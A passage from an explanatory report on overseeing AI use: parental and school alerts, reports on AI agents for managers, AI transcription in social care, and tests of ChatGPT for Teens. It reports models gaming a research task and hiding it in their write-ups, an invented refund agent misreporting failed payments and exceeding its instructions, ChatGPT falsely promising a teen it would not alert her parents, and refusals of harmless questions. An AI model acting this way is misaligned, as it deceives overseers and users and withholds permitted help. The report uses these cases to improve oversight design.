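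Interviews can reveal benefits and harms that a school should look for, but they can't measure how often either occurs. The RAND report found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, according to an Associated Press (AP) article in The Independent. EFF goes further than the report when it cites it as showing that monitoring may do more harm than good. Boudreaux told the AP that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors. EFF adds that each district decides how to respond to alerts, and that districts short of mental health staff often pass them to the police.

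Staff can support monitoring software even after a false alarm. In the Bend Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety*, a school employee recalls a student who had searched for "how to die" but was in no danger. The employee still valued the program because other alerts had allowed the school to step in. Such accounts show that alerts can start useful conversations, though staff can't know what would have happened without them.

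### Whether Beacon has reduced suicides

GoGuardian makes a much stronger claim for Beacon, citing *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint that compared 65 US counties with sustained Beacon use to 1,236 without it. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for population and region.

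The study used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how much each group changed over the same period. This removes the effects of fixed differences between the groups and of trends that affected both equally, but not the effect of anything else that changed only in the Beacon counties.

Several things other than Beacon could explain the gap. Districts that pay for Beacon may also hire more counsellors or train more teachers. Youth suicide fell across the country in 2022, and an expert quoted by Education Week (2023) thought larger school mental health programmes might be part of the reason. The 988 crisis line opened in July of that year, and AJMC (2026) reports that suicides among young people were then 11% below the projected number, with differences between states. Because the line is national, it can explain the gap only if people in Beacon counties used it more or benefited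 more from it. Counties also reopened their schools at different times after the pandemic, and youth suicide tends to rise when schools are in session.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Beacon can directly protect only the students it monitors, but the study measured suicide across whole counties. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people and they had the same risk as the rest, it would have to prevent about 53% of suicides among them to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. If it covered a quarter, preventing all of their suicides would lower the rate by only 25%.

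Small numbers also make the comparison less stable. In a county with 20,000 young people and an annual rate of 10 suicides per 100,000, two would die by suicide in an average year. One more or one fewer death would change that year's rate by half. Combining 65 counties reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The researchers wrote that causal conclusions were limited, and GoGuardian (2025) acknowledged this in an article about the study. Four months later, the company listed the result in a press release as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives". The study's abstract names no funder. GoGuardian's summary begins "We analyzed", which may repeat the abstract's wording or mean that employees took part. Whether the researchers have ties to the company affects how much weight the result deserves. For now, the result is a good reason to run a better study, such as one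 that introduces Beacon in randomly chosen districts first.

The company also estimates that Beacon has kept 18,623 students from physical harm, but this figure is much weaker. According to a footnote in the press release (GoGuardian, 2025), it is the number of at-risk students Beacon alerted schools to between March 2020 and July 2024. To estimate how many Beacon protected, the company would have to show how many were in danger, how many would have come to harm without an alert, and how many of those the school then helped.

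According to the same press release, Neosho's suicide rate was once 30 times the national average, and the district had no suicides in the four years after it introduced Beacon. But it started community programmes at the same time. A small district with such a high rate would also probably see fewer deaths in later years even if it changed nothing, because such peaks are partly due to chance.

### A response plan

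A family can agree on a plan for responding to alerts in a few minutes, but a school needs a written one with names and phone numbers. *The School Suicide Policy Evaluation Tool (SSPET)* (Wirthlin, Richards and colleagues, 2024) scored the suicide-prevention policies of every school district in Utah, and most scored towards the low end. Its criteria include what happens when a student returns to school after a crisis, which a plan focused on alerts could easily omit.

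| | Parent | School |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Speak with the child privately that day, or at once if the alert concerns suicide. | A named counsellor opens the alert, reads the context and sees the student that day. |
| Backup | Choose a second adult who can go to the child if the first is travelling or asleep. | If nobody confirms an urgent alert within 15 minutes, it goes to a second trained person, then a third. |
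| Nights and holidays | Let urgent alerts ring through the phone's silent mode. Don't rely on email. | Pay trained staff to be on call, or contract a crisis service. Tell families about any hours without cover. |
| Emergency services | Call if the child has taken something, is badly hurt, has a plan and the means to carry it out, or is missing and may be suicidal. | Call for the same reasons, or if the danger seems immediate and no safe adult can reach the student. |
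| Closing the alert | Agree on what happens next and when to check again. | Record what staff found, what they did, who knows and when someone will follow up. |

The 15-minute target is a suggestion, and a school should test whether its staff can meet it. A second adult is especially important as backup with ChatGPT because only one parent receives the notification. That parent can tell the second adult about an urgent alert without sharing the details.

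While waiting for help, an adult should stay with a child who may be suicidal and move medicines, weapons and other dangerous items out of reach. If the danger is less immediate, the family can call a crisis line together.

At night, a school should normally call a parent before asking the police to visit, unless the parent may be the danger or the delay could be fatal. Whoever calls the emergency services should explain that the concern came from software, quote the exact words and say whether anyone has spoken to the student. Officers who have heard only "suicide threat" may approach the house differently than if they knew the evidence was one line of a poem. The caller can also ask for a mental health crisis team, where one exists.

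An alert should stay open after someone reads it, until someone has found out whether the concern was real and whether the help arrived. If it was a false alarm, the adult should tell the child so, correct any record of it and delete the excerpt once nobody needs it. If Maya's parent learns on Friday about the comments in the canteen, the alert stays open while they decide what to do about lunch on Monday. On Monday evening her parent asks how it went. If she has eaten and feels able to go back the next day, they can agree to close the alert and to talk again in a week.

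## Adapting reports for managers and caseworkers

A manager may have to oversee employees who use AI, or an AI agent that does its own work. These call for different reports because an employee's log contains private matters that the manager doesn't need to see, and an agent's log contains far too many routine actions for anyone to read.

### Overseeing staff who use AI

Managers need very little of the log for most decisions about staff. To decide whether a team needs training, a manager can use counts for the whole team, such as how many people use the assistant and for which kinds of task. If an employee pastes customers' bank details into an outside chatbot, the manager needs to know when it happened, what kind of data it was and which chatbot received it. The report should leave out the rest of the conversation. Before collecting any of this data, employers have to check what notice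 the law requires.

The evidence from families and schools is only partly useful here. Nearly half of the monitored students in CDT's 2022 survey said they held back their true thoughts online, and employees might stop asking an assistant about things they are embarrassed not to know. But adults at work may expect some record-keeping, and they have a job to lose, so we can't predict from the student figures how many employees would hold back. The parents in Burke's study, most of whom opened an alert within an hour, are an even poorer guide to how managers would respond, because they were worried about their own child, while a manager may be responsible for thirty people.

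### What a manager needs from an agent's log

Privacy is a smaller concern when the manager is checking an agent, although the log can still contain customers' details and employees' instructions. The main difficulty is choosing what to include. Take an invented agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A manager without technical training needs six things from its log:

| Part of the log | What the manager needs to know | Example |
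|---|---|---|
| Goal | What someone told the agent to do, and within what limits | "Refund damaged orders, up to $100 each, if the customer sends a photo" |
| Changes | What the agent paid, sent, edited or deleted | A refund, or an email to a customer |
| Money and data | The total, the largest amount and whose personal details the agent opened | 36 payments, none above $100 |
| Permissions | Which access the agent used, and whether the task required it | Access to payments, but not to staff salaries |
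| Failures | What didn't work, and what the agent did next | A payment that failed three times |
| Reversibility | What the manager can still undo, and until when | A payment that the shop can cancel until 17:00 the next day |

The report can reduce the entries where the agent only read something to a single count, unless the agent opened a file unrelated to the task.

Anything the manager can't undo, or can undo only for a few more hours, belongs near the top of the report. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 computer science students using a general-purpose agent, found that they cared more about whether an action could be undone than about how much was at stake. The order of the tasks may have affected the result, and the researchers expect less technical users to be more cautious. The same priority makes sense for a manager, since a large payment that the shop can cancel this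 afternoon may matter less than a false accusation already sent to a customer.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million individual actions by agents running on the company's models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. A language model made those judgements without seeing what came before or after each action. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. The share may be higher for a refund agent, which routinely emails customers, because Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

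### Why approving every action works poorly

A company can make an agent ask permission before each action so that a person has full control, but people soon approve almost every request. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through each tester's session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those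 the testers refused.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A manager reviewing requests that involve real customers' money might well do better than 13.6%. Even so, the decline resembles alert fatigue and is a good reason not to send anyone hundreds of requests a day.

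The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Users often reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger. But it suggests that they think harder about one substantial decision than about a small one late in a long series.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. With a similar increase in experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent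 or give it missing technical information.

That style of supervision requires someone who is watching and can recognise a wrong step. A shop manager who reads a report the next morning can't interrupt anything. The shop therefore has to set limits in advance, such as a maximum payment, and delay refunds so that it can still cancel them.

### How well people find errors in an agent's work

Better displays have helped people find errors faster, but not more reliably. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. In the first, participants saw a long list of the agent's steps with short summaries in between, and missed small errors with important effects. The researchers then tried three other designs. Focusing on the steps gave people useful context, but could also give them a reason to trust the agent too much.

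For the last study, the researchers built a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The time saved would help a busy manager, but the extra confidence could be harmful, because a manager who feels sure the work is correct has little reason to check further.

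Even experts have trouble staying attentive. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's output. It also cites interviews in which 17 developers described supervising agents through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

Most tools for reading agent logs are made for people who build AI systems, according to *HANSEL* (2026), which proposes a display for ordinary users. It describes complete logs as overwhelming because they include every abandoned search and failed click. Links to the original web page can also mislead because the page may not open as the agent saw it, for example if the agent had sorted the results by price. A refund report should therefore link to a saved record of each payment.

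*AgentGUI* (2026) compares two displays by asking eight people about an agent's overall activity, use of time, files, typed commands and faults. Those questions suit an engineer, but a shop manager would also want to know whether the agent had paid the right customers. These studies mainly concern software, research and web tasks, so they do not directly measure how well a manager can supervise refunds, hiring or other office work from a short report.

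### Why the report should come from the log

Agents usually finish a task by writing their own summary. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives a strong reason not to use that summary as the report, even though it would be convenient. Owen and Bye's research group, Epoch AI, gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of time on AI chips each and asked them to invent a better way of training AI. When the models made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then reported only that score.

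The transcripts show both models had recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention them. Both write-ups also explained their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work.

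Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups misled mainly by leaving things out and weren't directly untrue. The researchers ended up checking all the results themselves.

This was a single, very difficult research task, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport routine work. But a refund agent could easily make the same kind of omission, for example by describing a request as "processed" when the payment had failed. Ordinary software should therefore compile the report's figures from records the agent can't edit, such as the payment company's list of transactions. The agent's reasons for its actions may still be useful if the report labels them as the agent's own account. If a language model writes the report's sentences, they need the same claim-by-claim checks as a summary of Maya's week.

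### From 400 actions to half a page

Suppose the refund agent deals with 40 customers on Tuesday, and its log contains 400 actions:

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Read an order, photo, message or rule | 306 |
| Made a payment | 36 |
| Emailed a customer | 40 |
| Marked an order "photo not needed" | 12 |
| Tried to make a payment and failed | 6 |

The agent's own summary is "I processed all 40 refund requests and emailed every customer." A manager who read only that would probably do nothing.

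Software can produce a more useful report in four steps:

1. *Set aside the reading.* The software checks that all 306 of these entries concern the 40 orders or the shop's rules, then leaves them out. That leaves 94 actions.
2. *Group the rest by customer.* The 94 actions become 40 cases.
3. *Compare each case with the instructions.* Each refund needs a photo, a single payment of no more than $100 and an email that matches what happened. Each refusal needs a reason that the rules allow. In 25 cases, everything is in order. In the other 15, the agent paid one customer twice, told two customers that money was coming when their payments had failed, and refunded 12 customers who had sent no photo.
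4. *Turn the exceptions into decisions.* The 12 refunds without photos have the same cause, so they need only one decision.

On Wednesday morning the manager receives this:

> **Refund agent, Tuesday**
>
> You have three decisions to make, the first by 17:00 today.
>
> 1. Should we cancel a duplicate payment? The agent paid one customer $64 twice. You can cancel the second payment until 17:00. After that, you would have to ask the customer to return it.
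> 2. How should we pay two customers? Payments of $45 and $80 failed three times each, but the agent told both customers that the money was on its way. We suggest a bank transfer and an apology today.
> 3. Should the agent give refunds without a photo? Your instructions require one, and nobody told the agent to ignore them. It made 12 such refunds, worth $612. You can cancel these until 17:00 too, but the customers are expecting the money. The agent will hold new requests without a photo until you answer.
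>
> The agent's task was to refund damaged orders, up to $100 each. Of 40 customers, 35 got refunds and two are still waiting. The agent refused the other three because their orders were more than 30 days old. It paid out $1,944, including the duplicate. No payment exceeded $100, and the agent used only its access to orders, payments and email.
>
> These figures come from the shop's payment and order records, not from the agent's summary. You can select any figure to see the entries behind it.

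If the agent had instead asked permission before each of the 94 actions, the second $64 payment would have looked like any other refund in a long series of requests. The report makes it stand out by comparing the payments with one another.

The third decision would be different if an employee had told the agent to skip the photos. The manager would then need to ask the employee why, since there may have been a good reason. When Anthropic reviewed flagged Claude Code sessions, it rated the severity of any harm separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A manager's report should make the same distinction, or the manager may blame an employee for something the agent did unprompted.

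Checks like these find only the problems that someone thought to write a rule for. They would miss a refund for a broken lamp when the photo showed a broken vase. The manager can partly make up for this by opening two of the 25 routine cases each day, chosen at random. If five of the 25 contained a hidden error, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (20/25 × 19/24) ≈ 0.37,

or about 90% over five similar days. If only one of the 25 contained an error, the chance would be 8% a day and about 34% over five days. Random checks are therefore good at finding common mistakes and poor at finding rare ones.

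On Tuesday, 15 of this agent's 40 refund cases needed attention, so the false-alarm calculation for children's chats, where serious events are very rare, doesn't apply here. The manager's problem would have been receiving 15 separate messages, even though all of them were correct.

### AI-written records in social care

Many caseworkers now use AI tools to record and transcribe their meetings and to draft case notes or assessments from the transcripts. One such tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studied these tools.

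The institute's research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). In the transcript of CELCIS's February 2026 webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the institute's researcher Oliver Bruff says the team conducted 39 interviews. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior managers and technical experts.

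Many of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some spent half as much time on documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes.

Social workers had also found serious errors. One draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker said in Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* that the error could have had implications later if they hadn't checked the draft. Other records contained the wrong names, and one child's file included someone talking about their cat. Bruff also described remarks about pets or the weather getting in the way of more important information, such as a child's distress at their parents' arguments. One social worker called a tool's language about children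 horrific.

Local authorities expect the social worker to check each draft, but there is little agreement on what checking involves. Some interviewees skimmed the draft for two minutes. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. None reported leaving errors in their own records, but some had seen apparent AI errors in colleagues' records. Perhaps unusually careful people agreed to the interviews, or perhaps people overestimate how many errors they catch.

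Interviews can't show how often errors reach the official file. According to CELCIS's transcript, councils' own evaluations mostly focus on time saved, and Parker notes that councils have no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy or bias. Parker also says that carefully used tools might produce records at least as good as an overworked social worker's own notes. A fair test would compare both kinds of record with a recording of the same meeting.

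Some councils also have managers check the notes. In the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said staff there must edit every note and their managers check that records are personal to the child or family. A manager who wasn't at the meeting can notice when a note reads like a template, but is unlikely to notice a plausible statement that nobody made.

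Bias can be even harder to detect. In a 2025 study at the London School of Economics, Sam Rickman had language models summarise the case notes of 617 older people, then summarise them again with only the person's gender changed. Summaries by Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, which could make women's needs seem smaller. A caseworker can't see this pattern by reading one woman's summary, even if it looks accurate, so whoever buys the tool needs to test for it.

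People who receive care seem to value human checking. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) compared attitudes to manual and automated note-taking. As Jed Meers explains in the CELCIS webinar, the researchers randomly gave English carers one of three descriptions of a needs assessment. In these, the social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the result, or used the tool with no mention of a check.

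Ratings were much lower on almost every measure when the description mentioned no check. With a check, the AI version scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on gathering enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The carers judged a short written description, so the experiment shows that they want a check, but not whether a two-minute check would satisfy them.

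### Keeping the recording

Someone checking a record months later may need the original audio. The legal charity JUSTICE warns that some tools delete it within 30 days by default, according to *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026). If a council relied on a record of suicidal thoughts in a case about a child's care, and the parent replied "I didn't say that", the court would have no recording to settle the dispute. A parent could also deny an accurate record, knowing that nobody could prove it was right. JUSTICE also warns that some tools use a language model to fill gaps where the sound is poor, which makes invented text more likely.

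Keeping every recording indefinitely would seriously intrude on the privacy of clients, who may have spoken about abuse, illness or other people. Hilborne reports that JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree on a standard. A reasonable rule would be to keep the audio until the client has had a chance to read and correct the record, and longer if a court case or complaint is likely. Access could be limited to people resolving a dispute. The client should know all this before agreeing to be recorded, and some clients will still refuse. In the institute's interviews, social workers described children who disliked being recorded because of earlier police interviews.

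### When caseworkers override a tool

Older research on a different kind of tool, risk-scoring software, helps explain when caseworkers can correct a machine. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-abuse hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20. The software uses county records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. After a call, a screener uses the score and the caller's account to decide whether the county should investigate.

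In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied what screeners did when a technical fault made the software display some scores that differed from the ones it should have shown. The screeners had changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong in this way, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study doesn't establish that each override was best for the child.

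For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed hotline workers in the same county. The workers used details from the call that the score left out, and they considered the child's immediate safety, while the score predicted events up to two years away. Both are good reasons to override a score, but the workers also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool, which could discourage a justified override.

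The screeners could notice a bad score because they had information that did not come from the software. When an AI tool writes the record of a meeting, only the people who were there have such information. A supervisor or judge who reads the record later may know only what the tool wrote about the meeting. The caseworker should therefore check the draft the same day, while they still remember the meeting well, and the client should be able to read it too.

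The tool could make that check manageable by listing the few statements most likely to affect a decision, such as any mention of danger, a diagnosis, an accusation or a deadline. It could put a short clip of the relevant audio beside each one. If a client had said "I can't go on like this" about a damp flat and the draft recorded suicidal thoughts, the caseworker would hear the difference. The caseworker would still have to read the whole draft for omissions. Neither the social-care interviews nor the Allegheny studies tested such a list, so a council would need to find out whether caseworkers catch more errors with it than with a quick read.

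## Testing a reporting system before relying on it

A reporting system can do well in a vendor's demonstration and still fail the people who depend on it. Before a family, school or council relies on one, someone should run it on conversations that experts have already judged, and compare what it does with what it should have done. Seven measures cover the path from an event in the log to its effect on the monitored person:

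| Measure | What to count | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Events needing action that produced no alert | Counting single messages instead of events |
| False alarms | Harmless conversations that produced an alert | Testing only with crises |
| Delay | Time from the first worrying message until an adult sees the alert | Averaging only the alerts that arrived |
| Faithfulness | Unsupported claims in a summary, and important facts it leaves out | Checking only what the summary contains |
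| Understanding | Readers who can explain what happened, who said what and what remains unknown | Asking readers whether the report was clear |
| Action | Readers who choose the step that experts agreed on beforehand | Asking readers whether the report was useful |
| Effect on the monitored person | Help, punishment, trust and willingness to confide | Asking only the overseer |

Average delay can be misleading on its own because it leaves out missed events. If a system sends alerts about two of ten serious events, both within ten minutes, and misses the other eight, its average delay is ten minutes or less. A parent needs to know the share of serious events that led to an alert within an hour, which in this case is only 20%.

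Measuring false alarms takes a lot of harmless conversations. If a system sends no alerts in 300 of them, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, enough to produce 500 false alarms in 50,000 conversations. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless conversations without an alert. A company can run that many automatically, but a school can't, so the school should ask the vendor for its test results and record what staff find after each alert during a trial period.

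### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published a test of ChatGPT for Teens, including its alerts to parents. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, some before the teen version launched (13 July to 17 August) and the rest after (25 August to 28 September). The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, partly because of the alerts.

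To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts registered as teenagers' and with no chat history, and linked each to a parent's account before the first message. They played four characters aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations had set lengths, ranging from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or up to an hour for two of the characters. The disclosures were explicit from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

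The testers did receive four alerts during several weeks of broader testing on two other accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent:

| Account | Prompts | Prompts that psychiatrists judged to warrant a crisis resource | Alerts | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within the hour of testing on the topic |

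Alerts may have become faster since 2025, when Common Sense Media found that they frequently arrived more than 24 hours late. But four alerts are too few to establish a trend, and the delays before and after the launch may have been measured from different starting points. For comparison, the institute reports that some mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a first disclosure.

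After the launch, ChatGPT sent no further alerts while the testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. That would make sense only if the later messages described no greater danger than the earlier ones.

In one conversation, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old girl that it wouldn't contact her parents, although notifications were on. A real teenager might trust that promise and confide in it, then find out that OpenAI had alerted her mother. Anyone testing a reporting system should ask the chatbot who can see the conversation and check the answer against the settings.

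### Why alerts per prompt is a poor measure

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in 450 prompts, a rate of 0.4%. This doesn't mean the system missed 99.6% of what it should have caught.

A parent usually needs one alert about an episode, however many messages it contains. If Maya had sent 25 messages on Thursday night about skipping lunch, one timely alert would have been ideal, but only 4% of the messages would have triggered an alert. A system that sent her parent 25 alerts would score 100% on that measure and be much worse.

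Many of the prompts also concerned problems that OpenAI had not said its alerts would cover. The 990 prompts before the launch spanned 13 clinical conditions, but at that time OpenAI described alerts only for suicide, self-harm and violent activity. Alerts about eating disorders began on 10 September, more than two weeks into the second period of testing. Even the 251 prompts that warranted a crisis resource may not all have warranted an alert, because giving a teenager a helpline number requires less evidence than telling a parent.

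A fairer test would divide the messages into episodes, have experts decide in advance which ones a parent should hear about, and count how many of those triggered an alert within an hour. The conversations on new accounts come closer to that standard, since each was a separate episode with an obvious need for help.

### OpenAI's reply and the testers' answer

OpenAI's main objection is that many of the new accounts weren't ready. Before publication, it told the institute that alerts can't work until a parent's and a teen's accounts have been linked for about three hours. It later added this to a help page. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the researchers "didn't wait long enough". The company also told the Associated Press that most of the testing might have finished before activation was complete, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails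 on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

The delay applies once, when a family links its accounts. A representative quoted by Tech Times UK said OpenAI uses this time to check the parent's identity, so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult or to someone dangerous. That is a good reason for a delay. The representative also said OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked, but its help page for parents doesn't mention this target.

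The institute then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. Its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that several accounts past the activation period had still produced no alerts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes on the institute's behalf that it saw failures "well beyond that window". Neither gives the number of accounts in each group, which would best settle the dispute.

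Both sides have interests here. OpenAI is defending a product, and Common Sense Media campaigns for stronger child protections. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose services it evaluates.

### How much the silent accounts can prove

A short calculation shows why the number of valid accounts matters. If a conversation of this kind has a probability *p* of producing an alert, the chance that *n* separate conversations all produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

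*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Valid trials, all without an alert | Highest alert rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 2 | 78% |

A trial is valid only if the accounts were already linked and OpenAI was already sending alerts about the kind of danger being tested. Two of the four characters had eating disorders, so any of their conversations that took place before 10 September, when OpenAI began sending alerts about eating disorders, should not count. At least some of their conversations probably took place later. The institute dates a screenshot from a free, linked account to 17 September, and that account's registered age, 16, matches one of the two characters.

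With six valid trials, the system could have alerted parents to at most 39% of such conversations. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the institute's minimum for detecting clear crisis disclosures is 95%. The evidence that alerts are unreliable on new accounts is therefore strong if six trials were valid, and weak if only one or two were. The limits assume that the trials were independent, but several followed the same character and backstory, so they provide somewhat less evidence than their number suggests.

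Proving that a system works takes more trials than showing that it fails. By the same calculation, the system would have to catch 59 clear disclosures in a row for a tester to establish that it catches at least 95% of such disclosures.

A related disagreement shows why companies should publish their own figures. The institute tested ChatGPT with 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, and found that the share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards. According to Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data show more hotline resources reaching under-18 users over the period. Both could be right, because real teenagers ask about a different mix of problems from the one in the test, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without its data.

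### Whether alerts depend on an account's history

The Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. It infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. If so, the system might not help a teenager like Maya, who has used a chatbot for homework and then discloses a crisis for the first time.

The inference is plausible, since a company could reasonably look for patterns over time to avoid false alarms. But the two kinds of account differed in other ways. The new accounts were free, while those that produced alerts were paid. Some of the new accounts may not have finished linking. The older accounts sent hundreds of crisis messages, so they had many more chances to trigger an alert.

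Chance alone could explain part of the pattern. Suppose every crisis message has a 2 in 251 chance of triggering an alert, the rate in the testing after the launch, whatever the account's history. If each new account sent 20 crisis messages, the chance of no alerts at all would be about 15% for 12 accounts and about 38% for six. The calculation assumes that messages are independent, which real ones are not, but it shows that a dozen accounts without alerts don't rule out the possibility that history has no effect.

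Both later alerts arrived within an hour of testing on their topic, which also fits the simpler explanation that the current conversation triggered them. AirDroid, which sells parental-control software, says that when it tested the feature in June 2026, conversations about self-harm produced ChatGPT alerts within two minutes. This is weak evidence against the idea that alerts are always slow or rare, because it is a vendor's brief account of its own test.

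A better experiment would use three groups of accounts: new ones, ones with three weeks of homework, and ones with three weeks of sensitive conversations. All would have the same subscription and have been linked for at least a day. Testers would then hold the same crisis conversation on each account. If only the third group produced alerts, the earlier sensitive conversations would be the likely cause. The homework group is the most important for families because it resembles ordinary use, and the institute extrapolated its conclusion about teenagers with that kind of history from the new accounts.

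OpenAI's staff review possible emergencies before alerting a parent, so every crisis invented for a test takes time that a real child may need. Testers should run no more conversations than they need to answer their question. They could also ask the company for a separate test channel, although it might then treat their accounts differently from everyone else's.

### Earlier tests of ChatGPT's parental controls

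*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of dangers: physical harm, pornography, privacy violations, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware. The researchers had a language model write questions in a child's voice. A program then reworded each question up to 15 times to find a version that drew an inappropriate reply. Finally, people typed selected questions into ChatGPT through a child's account with parental controls on, while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox.

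Alerts arrived most often for physical harm, occasionally for pornography and health advice, and never for privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware. One alert came four minutes after a question about fireworks, and another came 12 minutes after a question about medication for sadness. A question about finding out where another child lived produced no alert.

The lack of alerts in the four categories isn't necessarily a fault, because OpenAI presented its alerts as a response to acute danger and did not promise to report fraud or malware. A parent might still assume that "safety notifications" cover a child who is being tricked out of money, so the company should list what the alerts don't cover.

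ChatGPT also refused some harmless questions, including ones about anatomy for homework, historical texts that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. Parents weren't told about these refusals. The researchers recommend giving parents summaries that include them, so that families can adjust their settings. A monthly count would be enough for this, and wouldn't reveal that a 13-year-old had asked about anatomy.

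The study's biggest weakness is that it doesn't report the number of sessions. Seeing no alerts in five sessions about fraud would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to 45%, while seeing none in 300 would be compatible with a rate of only up to 1%. Without the count, a reader can't tell how strong the evidence is that these categories never produce alerts.

The questions may also differ from those real children ask, and Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge that no child-development specialist checked them. The rewording process favoured questions that ChatGPT did not refuse, and the alert system might miss such questions too. The researchers used a ChatGPT model as the main judge of ChatGPT's replies, although people checked all the replies it marked as inappropriate and a tenth of the rest. Problems with email delivery could also explain missing alerts.

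The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, ran a smaller test of OpenAI's parental controls using a simulated teen account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* reports problems with age checks, risky content, purchases within chats and delays before the controls took effect. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) dates the test to November 2025 and notes that the test can't show how the current product performs. OpenAI is now a FOSI member, according to FOSI's *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member*.

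According to OpenAI's current documentation, changes to parental controls may not take effect immediately, and some apply only to new conversations. A tester who changes a setting should therefore wait, start a new chat, and record when each step happened. The tester should also repeat the test whenever the company changes the model, the threshold or the wording, because the old result may no longer apply.

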